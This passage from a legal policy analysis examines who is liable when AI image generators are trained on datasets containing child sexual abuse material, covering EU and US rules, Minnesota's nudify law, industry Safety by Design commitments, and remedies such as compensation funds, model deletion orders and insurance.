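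Even if a court accepted that argument, the Directive would apply only if the builder supplied the dataset as part of a commercial activity. A free release can still be commercial, as when a company gives away a model to attract customers. But the Directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and it presumes that nonprofits supplying such software are not acting commercially. A dataset is not software, so the exemption does not literally apply, but a court would probably reason the same way about a nonprofit that gives data away. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) describes a copyright ruling, evidently the one in LAION's favour, in which the court accepted that a nonprofit offering free training data could rely on an exception for scientific research.

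The best counterargument rests on LAION's funding. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* notes that Hugging Face and Stability AI both paid for work on LAION-5B. A claimant could argue that Stability AI had in effect bought material for its product. But a donation is not a purchase, so she would need evidence that the company received something in return that others did not. In any case, LAION published both the original dataset and its cleaned replacement before the new rules applied.

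When a business builds free, non-commercial software into a product it sells, the business is liable for the software's defects and the original author is not. A university laboratory that releases a model outside any commercial activity would be exempt in the same way. This exemption reasonably protects volunteers, but it gives a careless nonprofit no new reason to scan its data. A victim would have to sue the nonprofit for negligence under national law.

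### Evidence about training data

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove claims based on fault. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that it would have let courts order providers of high-risk systems to disclose documents about how those systems worked. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the Council, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

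Victims of image generators probably lost little when the proposed disclosure duty was withdrawn, since most of these systems are not high-risk and the product rules also require disclosure. The withdrawal matters more for harms that the product rules exclude, such as the copying of a survivor's images. For that harm, she must prove fault under the ordinary law of the country where she sues.

The AI Act may help a victim learn whom to sue. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model, which can include a large image generator, to publish a summary of its training content (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)). A summary might reveal that a model used LAION's data or posts from a particular social network, but it would not list billions of individual files. The summary requirement also doesn't oblige the provider to search the data for CSAM, so a company could publish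 an accurate summary of a dataset that contains abuse images.

Other duties apply between businesses. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that providers of general-purpose models must pass information to companies that build on them, and that providers of high-risk systems need contracts with their suppliers. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its provider's duties, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. Only the information duty is likely to matter for an ordinary image app. That duty would be more useful here if it also required trainers to give app makers a record of their CSAM scans, with the dates, hash lists and number of matches.

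### Two bills in the US Senate

US Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would create a federal right to sue AI developers and deployers. The bill treats the selection of training data as part of a product's design, so a victim could argue that training a model on an unscanned dataset was careless design. She would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and a hash scan is an obvious candidate. She would also have to show that the careless choice was a proximate cause of her harm.

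Even a careful developer would be liable if its system was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". This wording is better for victims than the European reference to lawful behaviour. The bill also defines harm more broadly, including damage to reputation and emotional distress. Both girls in the Lyon example could claim under it. But the harm must come from the use of an AI system, so survivors might still have no claim if a company only copied their images for training.

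The bill uses the word "deployer" for anyone who operates an AI system, including a person at home. A user who deliberately uses a system against its intended purpose would be liable as if they had developed it, and so would an app operator that substantially modified a model. An operator that made no such changes could leave the case if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the operator would be liable instead. This would give app makers a reason to check who trained a model before building on it.

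The bill's rule for shared fault is badly drafted. When the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, each would be "jointly and severally liable" for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The first phrase suggests that each owes the whole loss, but the second suggests that each owes only a share. Under the comparative-fault shares in the earlier example, a victim whose abuser had no money could collect $280,000 from the trainer and the deployer if each owed only its share, or $1 million if each owed the whole loss. She could collect nothing from the dataset builder under this bill, because a dataset on its own is not an AI system.

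The US Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) addresses dataset builders. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to publish voluntary guidance on finding, removing and reporting child sexual abuse material in scraped datasets. The guidance would cover developers and "data collectors", but not people who only deploy or use a model. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) presents the bill as encouragement for developers, who it says often give offenders tools "unwittingly".

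In return, nobody could sue a company for detecting, removing or reporting CSAM in line with the guidance, unless it acted with gross negligence or worse. If a company scanned an old dataset and found 50 abuse images, a victim could not sue over how it handled those files during the scan, but she could still sue over a model it had already trained on them. The bill also does not expressly protect the company from prosecution. It would remove some of the legal risk of scanning, but a company would still have a reason not to scan if it feared finding that its existing models had been trained on abuse images.

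Neither bill is close to becoming law. The AI LEAD Act has been in committee since 29 September 2025 (BillTrack50, *AI LEAD Act*, 2025), and the PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act has been there since 22 July 2025 (BillTrack50, *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, 2025). Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* describes a broader proposal that would let people sue over harm to children on grounds like those in the AI LEAD Act. The proposal would also end Section 230's protection, which could otherwise block some of these suits.

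### Minnesota's law on nudify tools

Minnesota puts the duty on whoever offers the tool, and the state does not have to trace an image to any training data. Since 1 August 2026, a company can face a penalty of $500,000 for each "access, download, or use" that breaks the state's law, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). If one user made 7,000 unlawful images, as a man allegedly did with Grok, the total could reach $3.5 billion.

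xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general in July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, as CyberScoop reports. It complained of strict liability with no safe harbour and said that it would have to restrict Grok's image editing. The judge refused an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's signing and then filed three days before it took effect. That decision concerned the delay rather than free speech. In September xAI also lost its request to block the law while the case continues.

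Techdirt argues that Minnesota's law is too broad because it is not limited to images made without consent, and could apply to someone who edits a picture of themselves. The state's highest court had earlier explained how a law on nonconsensual images could satisfy the First Amendment, but legislators did not follow that model. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported an earlier version of the bill but later opposed it.

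The objection about consent is a good one, and legislators could meet it by adding an exception. The EU ban already depends on consent. But merely asking an app's users to tick a box saying that the person pictured agreed would protect almost nobody.

### Safety by Design as a standard of care

Companies have also written standards for themselves. In 2024 the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human published commitments called Safety by Design. Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed at the launch, and Invoke joined later. Thorn does not list xAI or Runway among the signatories.

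The commitments cover each stage of a model's life. During development, companies promise to remove CSAM from their training data and report it, to address the risk of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content, and to test their models for abuse. Before and during release, they promise to assess models for child safety and to block abusive requests and output. Sites that share models promise to assess the ones they host. After release, companies promise to keep their safeguards up to date and to stop their services from spreading tools made for abuse.

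The promise to keep images of children separate from adult sexual content in training data is the most useful addition to a duty to scan, because the experiments suggest that mixing the two can give a model the ability to produce CSAM even when its training data contains none. Thorn says that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on both CSAM and this mixture, and calls it a "uniquely high risk". Runway released that model, building on work with a research group in Munich. Stability AI supplied computing power, and the data came from LAION. Each could have assumed that another had checked the images, which is why a standard must name who is responsible at each stage.

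Most of what the public knows about compliance comes from the companies. Several signatories have described scanning their training data, but scanning doesn't establish whether they kept depictions of children separate from adult sexual content. Thorn publishes progress reports with information from the signatories, and is working with standards bodies on rules that outside auditors could use to check companies. Until such audits exist, a signature is weak evidence that a company took care.

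A court could still use the commitments to decide what reasonable care requires. A company that signed would struggle to argue that the precautions were impractical, and one that did not sign would have to explain why it could not do what its competitors had promised. The commitments date from 2024, so they are less useful against someone who trained a model in 2022. But courts can require more care than is usual in an industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios that could have warned of a storm, even though most tugs had none. The same reasoning could apply to hash matching, which was already an established technology when LAION built its dataset.

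### A fund, a deletion order and insurance

Some remedies would avoid dividing one victim's loss among several companies, and others would make her more likely to collect her share.

| Remedy | Who pays | What someone must prove | What the victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry fund | AI companies, through a levy | That she belongs to a group the fund covers | A fixed or graded payment |
| Deletion order | The company that loses its model | That the company used data unlawfully | An end to that company's use of the model, but usually no money |
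| Liability insurance | The company's insurer, from premiums | The company's liability, as in any lawsuit | Damages, up to the policy's limit |

The EU's Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", for people who cannot find a liable company or whose defendant is insolvent. Britain has had a similar scheme since 2014 for people with mesothelioma who cannot trace a responsible employer or its insurer. Insurers fund it through a levy, which they pay even if they never covered the employer at fault. An AI fund could likewise compensate a girl when nobody can identify the app that made the picture of her.

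The cost depends mainly on who qualifies. The reserve under the 2018 restitution law pays each eligible victim $45,969. If an industry fund paid that much to all of the roughly 13,200 victims in NCMEC's database in 2017, it would need

13,200 × $45,969 ≈ $607 million.

The largest AI companies could together afford that. Paying the same amount to each of the estimated 1.2 million children whose pictures people turned into sexual deepfakes in one year would cost about $55 billion. A fund that included these children would have to make much smaller payments or cover only therapy and the removal of images.

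A levy based on sales alone would charge careful and careless companies at the same rate. A fairer scheme would charge less to companies that pass an independent audit and let the fund recover money from companies that broke the law. A victim should also be able to accept a payment from the fund and still sue, with the court deducting that payment from any damages. Otherwise a company could avoid ever disclosing its training data by paying the levy.

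A deletion order suits a survivor whose main complaint is that a company used her images at all. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has obtained several such orders. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum, which had misled people about how it used their photographs, had to delete the face recognition models it had built from them. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built from children's data collected without proper parental consent, and to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete face images and the models derived from them. All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the Commission could force deletion on a company that fought it.

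A survivor would not need to show that her pictures changed the model's output, because using them is itself the wrong. A company might therefore object that a few files among billions make it disproportionate to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator could give the company time to train a replacement on clean data, and reserve immediate deletion for companies that knew about the images or ignored warnings. The threat of deletion would still give companies a strong reason to scan their data before training, when removing a picture costs almost nothing.

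Deletion works much better for a closed service than for an open-weight model. Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, but it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. The Federal Trade Commission has little power over genuine nonprofits, so it could not easily order a dataset builder like LAION to delete its work.

Insurance can pay a claim when a small app company has no money, though it does not make the claim easier to prove. An insurer might also require hash scans and output filters before it offers cover. Governments could make cover compulsory, as most do for drivers, and app stores could check for it before listing an image app. An anonymous operator abroad would ignore the requirement, but would then lose access to those stores.

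Insurers may be unwilling to cover harm from generative AI. In January 2026, new standard policy wording from Verisk, a company that drafts forms for US insurers, gave them the option to exclude it. When the EU reviews its Directive, it will have to examine the availability of product liability insurance. If cover is scarce or very expensive, someone entitled to collect the whole loss from a small developer may recover little of it.

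Insurance also complicates a victim's choice of what to prove. California bars insurers from paying for losses that a customer caused wilfully. In the earlier example of a $1 million loss with 10% of the fault on Stability AI, the girl could collect $145,000 if the company had been careless, and an insurer might pay it. If she proved that the company had acted intentionally, it could owe her the full $1 million, but all of it would have to come from the company's own assets.
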